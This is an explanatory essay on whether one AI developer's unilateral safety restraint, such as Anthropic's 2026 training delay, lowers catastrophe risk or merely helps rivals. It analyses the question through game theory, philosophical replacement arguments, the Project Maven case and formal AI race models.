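# When one AI developer's restraint changes outcomes, and when it only helps less careful rivals

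## What counts as unilateral restraint, and what would it mean for it to work?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Unilateral restraint is any step one of these developers takes for safety that slows it down or narrows what it sells, without an agreement that binds its rivals to do the same. Such a step may lower the risk of a catastrophe, raise it or leave it unchanged. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted first on the doubt that restraint by one company would help and later on the hope that it would. In February it dropped its promise to pause development alone if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces this change mainly to Anthropic's worry about falling behind less careful rivals. In November Anthropic alone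 delayed training its next model, by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### The kinds of restraint and their costs

A developer that pauses training loses time. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's six-week training delay "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic continued research and development on a smaller scale during the delay, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, so it probably lost somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

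A developer that delays or limits a release gives up revenue and any advantage of being first to market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages: patents or secrets that keep a product superior, customers who find it troublesome to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. A developer can also keep a finished model from its own staff while it runs more tests. This slows its research, and the effect is growing because developers now use their models to build the next ones. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

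A developer that refuses a customer or declines to build a product loses the sale. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that will not build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it may undermine civil liberties.

Extra spending on safety takes people as well as money. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Their salaries stay the same, but Anthropic gives up the capability work they would have done. Safety can also make the product worse, as when a speed limit makes a self-driving car slower.

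Finally, a developer can publish a policy that commits it to stop or add safeguards under named conditions, which limits its freedom to act later. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. But the promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive measures or even a pause. When Anthropic withdrew the promise, some observers lost trust in its other commitments.

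These costs are not always large. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and often faces clearer regulation. When these benefits outweigh those of being first, it loses little by holding back. Investors may not mind either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

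### The counterfactual effect and its four parts

Restraint works if it makes the outcome better than it would have been without the restraint. This difference is called the counterfactual effect, and comparing risk before and after a pause does not measure it. Risk may rise throughout a pause because the technology is advancing everywhere, and still end up lower than if nobody had paused.

Part of the effect of restraint is to reduce the risk the developer itself creates. A delay gives the developer time to test how its model behaves and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The benefit to the world depends on how much of the total risk comes from that developer.

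Another part is the response of rivals, who may slow down or speed up because one developer held back. Anthropic (2026) credits its first safety policy, of September 2023, with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing is consistent with imitation, but all three companies may have been responding to the same outside pressure. Rivals can also follow a developer that weakens its commitments, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

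Restraint may also change who leads. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". How strong this argument is depends on the care gap, the difference in catastrophe risk between a world where the restrained developer leads and one where a rival leads. If the rival is just as careful, a change of leader doesn't increase that risk.

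The remaining part works through governments, staff and public expectations. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act. Amodei describes a smaller mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and he gives no figures. Anthropic's review of its own policy was less positive about the effect on governments. The company had hoped its danger thresholds would create agreement about the risks, but found its tests too ambiguous to make a strong case to outsiders.

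An example with invented numbers shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose developer A leads developer B by two months and delays a release by three. A's extra testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. B sees a chance to reach the market first and cuts its own testing short, which adds 1 point. B was always the less careful of the two and now leads, which adds another 2. A's public explanation leads a legislature to require tests of every developer a year earlier than it otherwise would have, which subtracts half a point. Overall, the risk rises by half a point, although A's own model is safer. If the earlier testing requirement subtracts 2 points instead, the same delay lowers the overall risk by 1 point.

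The disagreement over Anthropic's strategy has a similar structure. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards good practice, and he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads rivals to compete on both superintelligence and better practice, which is not worthwhile if the best available practice is still inadequate. On Amodei's premises, a leader that slows down accelerates the field less but also loses some of its influence over other companies.

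### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps mainly with analysing how rivals respond. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is already making a best response, so none gains by changing its choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other.

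In the tables below, developers A and B each hold back or race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is A's best response whatever B does. If B holds back, A earns 12 by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A earns 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and earn 1, although each would earn 10 if both held back. If A holds back anyway, its payoff drops from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 12. B will not follow in a single round of this game, because holding back would reduce its payoff to 10.

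The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma. The numbers here follow Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, who apply the game to states:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff from racing past a restrained rival has changed, from 12 to 2. Winning might be worth so little because the winner would probably lose control of what it had built. B now does best by matching whatever A does, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Whether B follows A's restraint depends on whether B believes that A has really held back and will continue to.

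Askell and colleagues put the choice in a form that shows how much belief it takes. Let *a* be A's payoff when both hold back, *b* when A holds back alone, *c* when A races alone and *d* when both race. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. A does better to hold back if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*.

This holds for the stag hunt payoffs whenever *p* is above one in nine, but it doesn't hold for the prisoner's dilemma payoffs at any value of *p*. Reassurance is useless in the prisoner's dilemma unless something also changes the payoffs.

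The same letters can be used to distinguish strategic complements from strategic substitutes. A gains *a* − *c* from holding back if B holds back, and *b* − *d* if B races. If *a* − *c* is larger, B's restraint makes A want to hold back more, so the two developers' restraint is complementary, as in the stag hunt (8 against −1). If *a* − *c* is smaller, one developer's restraint is a substitute for the other's. Suppose two developers each believe that the world can survive one reckless company but not two. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would race, and race if it were sure the other would hold back. Askell and colleagues note that more trust lowers the incentive to cooperate in such anti-coordination games. In this example, a developer that convinces its rival it will hold back removes the rival's reason for caution.

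Sources disagree about which game AI developers are playing. The Axios report of July 2026 called their situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and by then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition accepting that no company could slow down alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same view to people who want their country to win the race, and disputes it, arguing that racing is riskier and less rewarding than they suppose. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that the dangers of a race between states turn it into a stag hunt. Both arguments depend on judgements about how large the danger is, and a rival that judges it smaller will see different payoffs.

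Roussel and colleagues make this dependence explicit in a model where two states choose whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds humans in almost all economically relevant work. Racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both think it would be mild enough, both race. Under some conditions in between, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does too. Under others, the leading state pauses out of fear while the state behind keeps racing, because it sees a chance to overtake and is less worried about the danger. Pausing is then a sound choice for the leader but gives the follower no reason to pause too. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and companies, unlike states, answer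 to customers, investors and regulators, so only the structure of the model carries over to them.

The players might not even want mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players each earn 2 in a round and two safe players each earn 1. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. They do better with mutual safety only if that risk exceeds about 13%. Below that level, they would reject even a binding agreement, however great the danger to everybody else.

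### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start with the incentives companies have to make ordinary products safe. Customers pay more for products they know to be safe, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. They argue that all three incentives are weaker for AI because buyers cannot inspect a complex model, developers and regulators are poor at measuring its risks, and much of the harm may fall on people who neither made nor bought it.

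Competition then weakens the remaining incentives to invest in safety. A company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The companies end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem: all would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it would gain by defecting. Cooperating here means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, and companies that do so can still compete in everything else. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but the authors think these companies avoid such a slide because regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

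The paper names five factors that make cooperation likelier, each of which corresponds to a term in the inequality above:

- high trust, meaning more confidence that others will cooperate (a higher *p*)
- shared upside, a better result when all cooperate (a higher *a*)
- low exposure, a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher *b*)
- low advantage, a smaller gain from exploiting the cooperation of others (a lower *c*)
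- shared downside, a worse result when all defect (a lower *d*).

Small changes in these terms can turn one game into the other. If courts in the prisoner's dilemma above imposed damages worth 3 on a developer that races past a restrained rival, that developer's payoff would fall from 12 to 9 and the game would become a stag hunt. A developer would then do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If safety-minded customers also made holding back alone worth 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to one third.

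A developer acting alone has most influence over whether rivals trust it and how much it loses if they don't show the same restraint. It can build trust by opening its work to outside scrutiny, so that rivals don't have to take its word, and it can try to limit its losses by looking for customers who will pay for caution. Changing how much a rival gains by racing past it is largely up to legislators and courts, and that gain is larger when the leading companies are close together.

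The argument is theoretical and assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The paper also warns that single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is, since companies that meet repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence. But it adds that very rapid progress would bring AI development closer to a single round. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that speed, a rival has fewer chances to reciprocate restraint before the lead changes.

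## If someone else will do it anyway, does holding back make a difference?

When one developer holds back, a rival may replace it by building the same system, taking the same contract or serving the same customer. If this replacement is complete and immediate, the developer gives something up without preventing any harm.

### The replacement argument

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will do the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but consequentialists, who judge actions only by their consequences,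 have difficulty refuting it.

The argument against holding back is that a decision should be judged only by the difference it makes to the outcome. If one AI developer doesn't build a dangerous system, a rival will build an equally dangerous one just as soon. Refusing would therefore prevent nothing and leave the developer worse off, so the developer should go ahead.

The argument is stronger if the replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams gives an example in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*. George, a chemist with a family to support, hears about a job in a laboratory that works on biological and chemical weapons. He opposes such research, but the other candidate has no scruples about it and would pursue it with more zeal. By taking the job, George would slow the research. AI developers who believe they are more careful than their rivals can reason the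 same way.

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks the common reply "What if everyone did the same?" fails. A fair version of the question has to describe the situation fully, including what other people would do. If every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, the same research would go on. Leaving out other people's behaviour changes the answer but can lead to terrible advice. A state that ignored how others would react might conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed as the only one that did.

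Glover also rejects an appeal to fairness. If some of the people pushing a car uphill stop, the others can complain because they have to push harder, but nobody finds it harder to vote because a neighbour stays at home. Fairness gives a developer even less reason to hold back alone, because its rivals aren't yet holding back, so it wouldn't be leaving its share of the work to them if it carried on.

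### Partial and delayed replacement

Glover's own answer is to count all the other effects of refusing. Even if someone else will do the work, refusing may lead to a better outcome, because the replacement may do less of it or start later.

Suppose a developer has built a model that helps criminals break into computer systems. Releasing it would cause $10 million of damage a month for 24 months, until software makers had repaired the weaknesses it exploits, for a total of $240 million. If the developer withholds the model, a rival releases a substitute three months later that does 80% as much damage, or $8 million a month for the remaining 21 months. That totals $168 million, so withholding the model prevents $72 million of damage, or 30%. Of this, $48 million is because the substitute is less harmful and $24 million is because it arrives later.

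More generally, if a rival makes up a share *s* of the harm after a delay *d*, and the danger would have lasted for a period *T*, the share of harm prevented is

1 − *s*(1 − *d*/*T*).

The delay is valuable here because the repairs finish on the same date either way. If software makers began work only after a release, the damage would last 24 months whoever caused it. The delay would then postpone the harm without reducing it, and withholding the model would prevent only $48 million in damage. A delay reduces harm only if someone uses the time to improve protection, or if protection is improving anyway.

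A less careful rival can cancel the benefit of the delay. If its model did about $11.4 million of damage a month instead of $8 million, the total would again be $240 million. Climate economists study a similar problem called carbon leakage, where one country's cut in emissions leads to higher emissions elsewhere.

The calculation leaves out what people would otherwise do with their time. Glover's scientist can look for more useful research if he turns down the weapons job. The candidate who takes it might have done something useful instead, but Glover thinks this less likely, because most applicants don't choose their work for its social value. For a developer, the comparison is between what its own engineers do after it refuses a project and what the rival's engineers would have done if they hadn't taken it on. If the rival has to move people from an equally dangerous project, the refusal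 makes the world somewhat safer, even if the rival does all the work the developer refused.

A refusal can also influence others. A scientist who turns the job down on principle may make such work slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, whereas a disappointed applicant would probably just complain that jobs are scarce. Glover adds that taking the job and secretly working slowly has its own drawback, since habitual deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life. But he admits that most people have little influence, though someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. In this respect, the leading AI companies are more like Russell than like an unknown chemist.

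This influence can create what Glover calls a spiral, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling. One developer's refusal might start a spiral towards caution, but nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will move. Glover thinks one should accept the replacement argument when such side effects don't outweigh the case for taking part.

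### Small chances of large effects

A developer may admit that the industry does harm but think its own part is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager to make a noticeable difference. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, here one hundredth. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

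Other harms happen all at once, when a total crosses some threshold. Most contributions to these harms change nothing, just as one more vote seldom changes who wins an election. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that consequentialists still have a reason not to contribute, because any one act might make the difference. His argument doesn't rely on dividing responsibility among the contributors, which can mislead. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, crediting each with five lives would wrongly discourage the fifth from leaving to save somebody else.

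Kagan's example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order, which would lead farms to raise 25 more chickens. The expected effect is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, which is also the average effect of a purchase. The size of the order doesn't matter, because for any threshold *T* the chance is 1/*T* and the effect is *T*. Kagan allows one exception, for a customer who knows for certain that 66 other people will buy that day, since a 67th purchase won't trigger an order.

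The same reasoning could apply to a developer that cancels an order for 10,000 computer chips. If the manufacturer expands production by a million chips at a time, the cancellation has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the production of a million chips, so it reduces expected production by 10,000 chips.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people usually know more about thresholds than Kagan assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour have the rest for almost nothing. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. One extra sale would lead to one extra shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run. The real chance is far lower because sales have never come near 18,000, so the expected effect of one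 extra sale is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack. Shops sell leftover meat for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their land and costs. The slack can be small if it is reliable. A chip manufacturer with a waiting list clearly has slack, because it can sell the 10,000 cancelled chips to the next customer and produce as many as before.

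One act can also matter more than average when we know where the threshold lies. If Richard's other sales were equally likely to be any number from 17,900 to 18,100, one more sale would have about a 1 in 200 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts, an expected effect of about 25 shirts.

Budolfson's objection is therefore strongest when a developer refuses a customer who has several other suppliers. It is weaker when only a few companies can do the work, because one that refuses is harder to replace. It is weakest when the outcome is known to be close, such as when an industry agreement needs one more member.

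### Rivals who reason alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate. Economists already used "rational" for players who defect, so he called his idea superrationality. He never published a full theory, but the decision theory researcher Abram Demski infers from his examples the principle that, in a symmetric game, a player should reason as if they controlled the other player's choice too. Two players who think the same way will make the same choice, so they can expect to either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation.

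Even when people reason alike, it isn't always best for all of them to hold back. Hofstadter's *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1985) describes an oil trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a fortune to whoever replies, provided nobody else does. If all of them reply or none do, nobody wins. Their best shared policy is for each to reply with a probability of 1 in 20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

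Hofstadter also ran an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with twenty people he knew. Each person made a single choice, which applied in their game with each of the others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each, although everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated. Even in this small and sympathetic group, the players did not think enough alike for the cooperators to benefit.

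Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) shows what the disagreement is about. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take or leave a visible $1,000. The player also receives a closed box, which contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 and is empty otherwise. The choice cannot affect what is in the box, but players who leave the $1,000 usually find the million.

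Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into a prisoner's dilemma by replacing the predictor with a second player. Each player can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves their own $1,000 alone. If the two think somewhat alike, the other player's choice serves as a prediction of one's own. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, which here can mean leaving the money.

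The required likeness between the players is small. Lewis averages the probability that the other player takes the money if I take it and the probability that the other player leaves it if I leave it. Leaving the money has the higher expected value if this average is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the average only has to exceed 50.05%.

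The requirement is stricter in the earlier prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever A makes. A can expect 10*q* from holding back and *q* + 12(1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better if *q* is above 12/21, or about 57%.

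Company A's choice is evidence about company B's only if it changes A's estimate of what B will do. Two companies that each race 95% of the time for unrelated reasons will make the same choice in about 90% of cases, but neither company's choice is evidence about the other's. If A thinks B has a 5% chance of holding back when A races, the evidence favours restraint only if A thinks that chance is above 15.5% when A holds back.

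Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however alike the players were. Causal decision theorists like him count only what an act causes. My choice doesn't affect the other player's, so taking the $1,000 leaves me $1,000 better off whatever the other player does. Some people object that those who leave the $1,000 tend to end up richer. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the player never had a choice about whether the million was there.

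Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis underrates his own comparison. If I have an exact double elsewhere in the universe, my throwing a stone guarantees that he throws one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done.

AI companies are not doubles, because they differ in their investors, their position in the race and how dangerous they think the race is. They also make many of their decisions publicly and at different times. Once company B has seen company A pause, B learns nothing new about A from its own choice, and in a single prisoner's dilemma B still does better by racing. Shared reasoning therefore gives developers some reason for restraint when they decide independently and have similar views, but only if they accept evidential decision theory. It is a weak basis for expecting a particular rival to follow a public pause.

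### Refusing to take part

Some people would refuse to take part in a wrong even if they were certain that somebody else would replace them. Williams argues that consequentialism leaves too little room for this attitude because it makes people as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they do. In his example, George, a chemist, is offered a job in weapons research that a more zealous candidate will take if he refuses, so George's convictions count for little. Williams thinks people who treat such convictions as just another feeling to weigh lose their integrity, the connection between what they do and what they most deeply believe.

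Refusal is harder to defend in Williams's other example. A traveller in South America comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thinks it isn't obvious that the traveller should accept, but doesn't claim that he should refuse.

Glover replies that refusing keeps the traveller's hands clean but leaves other people worse off. He also doubts that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a moral feeling. For example, someone disgusted by experiments on animals might consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was too strong. The objection also depends on a disputed distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Glover can admire a traveller who cannot bring himself to shoot, because a horror of killing is a good trait, and still think his decision wrong.

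People who reject consequentialism need not accept this. Budolfson notes that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same with one fewer attacker. A developer could likewise refuse to build a weapon because it believes that doing so would wrong the people the weapon is meant to kill. That may be reason enough to refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing makes anyone safer.

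### Google and Project Maven

Google was replaced after it withdrew from Project Maven, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 again raised the question of whether holding back makes a difference. The US Department of Defense set up Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. When Google's role became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

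Other companies soon took over. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a young defence company, was working on Maven. In December Business Insider reported that the data company Palantir had taken on work that Google had given up. Because Google completed its contract, the Pentagon had nine months to find successors. According to The Intercept, the new contractor planned to run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project.

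In the formula above, the share made up was probably close to 1 and the delay was short. The withdrawal clearly didn't stop the project. Google's engineers might have built a better system sooner if Google had stayed, but public records don't establish whether they would have.

Google's own conduct changed more. On 7 June 2018 it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The staff protest was a reason for both decisions and for the withdrawal from Maven, so the withdrawal may not have caused them.

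Google's largest competitors did not follow either. In the same month, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both defended working with the military. The three companies sold similar services and had seen the same controversy but reached different conclusions, which is evidence against the hope that rivals will reason alike. Google later moved closer to its competitors' position. In December 2022 it won a share of the contract that succeeded JEDI, and in February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

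## How much does risk fall if one developer slows and the others keep racing?

After Google left Project Maven, other companies did nearly all the work it had given up. A race to build more capable AI is different, because every developer adds to the danger and one that slows down at least reduces its own contribution. Total risk may still fall only a little, or even rise, depending on how the others respond. Two mathematical models estimate the effect, but their inputs are assumptions, so they are better for comparing kinds of restraint than for predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

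### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

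If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster gives every team 0. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. The second team can accept defeat, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − Δ. It will accept defeat if

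(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.8 and cut the risk to 20%.

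Armstrong and colleagues look only at equilibria, but the payoffs in their model imply what happens if this leader commits to more safety than it can maintain and still win. Suppose it raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5. The second team can now win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it prefers this to losing, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.25. The risk of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. If the leader commits to complete safety instead, the second team can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the risk falls to about 20%. In this two-team race, raising the leader's safety level lowers the risk only if the increase is greater than its lead.

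The second team is safer in the last case because it cuts its precautions only as far as it must to win. A rival that cared less about safety might cut them further. The leader would also be tempted to break its commitment, since it could win again by lowering its safety very slightly. The second team would then lower its own, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader was back at 0.4.

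Enmity can change too. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by developers to give part of any extremely large profits to good causes, so that losing the race is less bad. In the example above, suppose both teams pledge half their winnings and consider the donations 20% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader can choose a safety level of 0.72. However, one version of the pledge takes effect only after every competitor has signed.

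### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI developers. Each starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and tries to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each sets its speed by choosing what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% of its compute goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

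A developer that puts half its compute into capability research finishes in 18 months. Halving that share delays it by only about four months. The delay is short because research has diminishing returns to compute, and because each developer's compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, if one hasn't happened already. Part of it comes from using a dangerous model and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts, and a year of research lowers the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. Delay gives this knowledge time to grow before the most dangerous stages, but it also means more months with dangerous models. With Gan's main inputs, the benefit of the added knowledge is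 larger than the harm from the extra months.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Gan assumes a 75% risk when all three developers race at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π, worth 3*B*. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with one third if all three are level.

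Gan then asks how much good a month's delay must do before a developer will accept it. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month lowers the cumulative hazard when everyone delays. A developer acting alone accepts the month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later. The sensitivity of the contest, κ, is how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*). In Gan's baseline, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half.

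The formula is easier to follow from one developer's point of view. A month's delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff through discounting. It also lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs another 2.5%. The total is 2.75%. In return, everyone's chance of survival improves, but only by about a third of *V*, because the other two developers haven't slowed down. The month is worthwhile for the developer only if *V* is at least three times 2.75%:

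3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or about 8.3%.

Delay is far easier to justify under a common rule, which binds every developer at once. If all three wait a month, nobody's odds change, and the hazard falls by the full *V*. The only loss is the 0.25% from discounting, so the month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25%. The threshold for a developer acting alone is 33 times as high.

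Developers acting separately spend 50% of their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk. The common rule that is best for them jointly lowers the research share to 0.06%, extends the race to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. A rule that could delay them by at most a year would cut the risk only to 47%.

The 8.3% hurdle reflects an assumption about how strong competition is, not a measurement of it. Gan assumed that racing developers would devote 50% of their compute to capability research and set κ to match. In the model, neither of the two forces in the formula would produce that share alone. If speed didn't affect who won the prize, developers would devote only 0.33% to research. If they competed for the prize but counted all the hazard their own research added, they would devote 3.1%.

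### One developer slows down

To test unilateral restraint, Gan fixes the share of compute that one developer spends on capability research and lets the other two choose their best responses. Before that developer slows, all three spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and the risk is 75%.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all adopt that share | Share of the possible gain |
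|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one developer almost stops and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. If a common rule held every developer to the same research share, the risk would fall by 69 points, so the developer achieves 27% of that reduction by acting alone. About 14 of the 18 points come directly from its own lower hazard. The other 4 come from the rivals cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, which delays them by only about two months.

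The 27% figure makes restraint look weaker than some other measures do. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%, and the cumulative hazard falls by about 41% of the amount it would fall under the common rule. The 27% figure is lower because, when risk is high, the first cuts in hazard lower the chance of catastrophe by relatively few percentage points.

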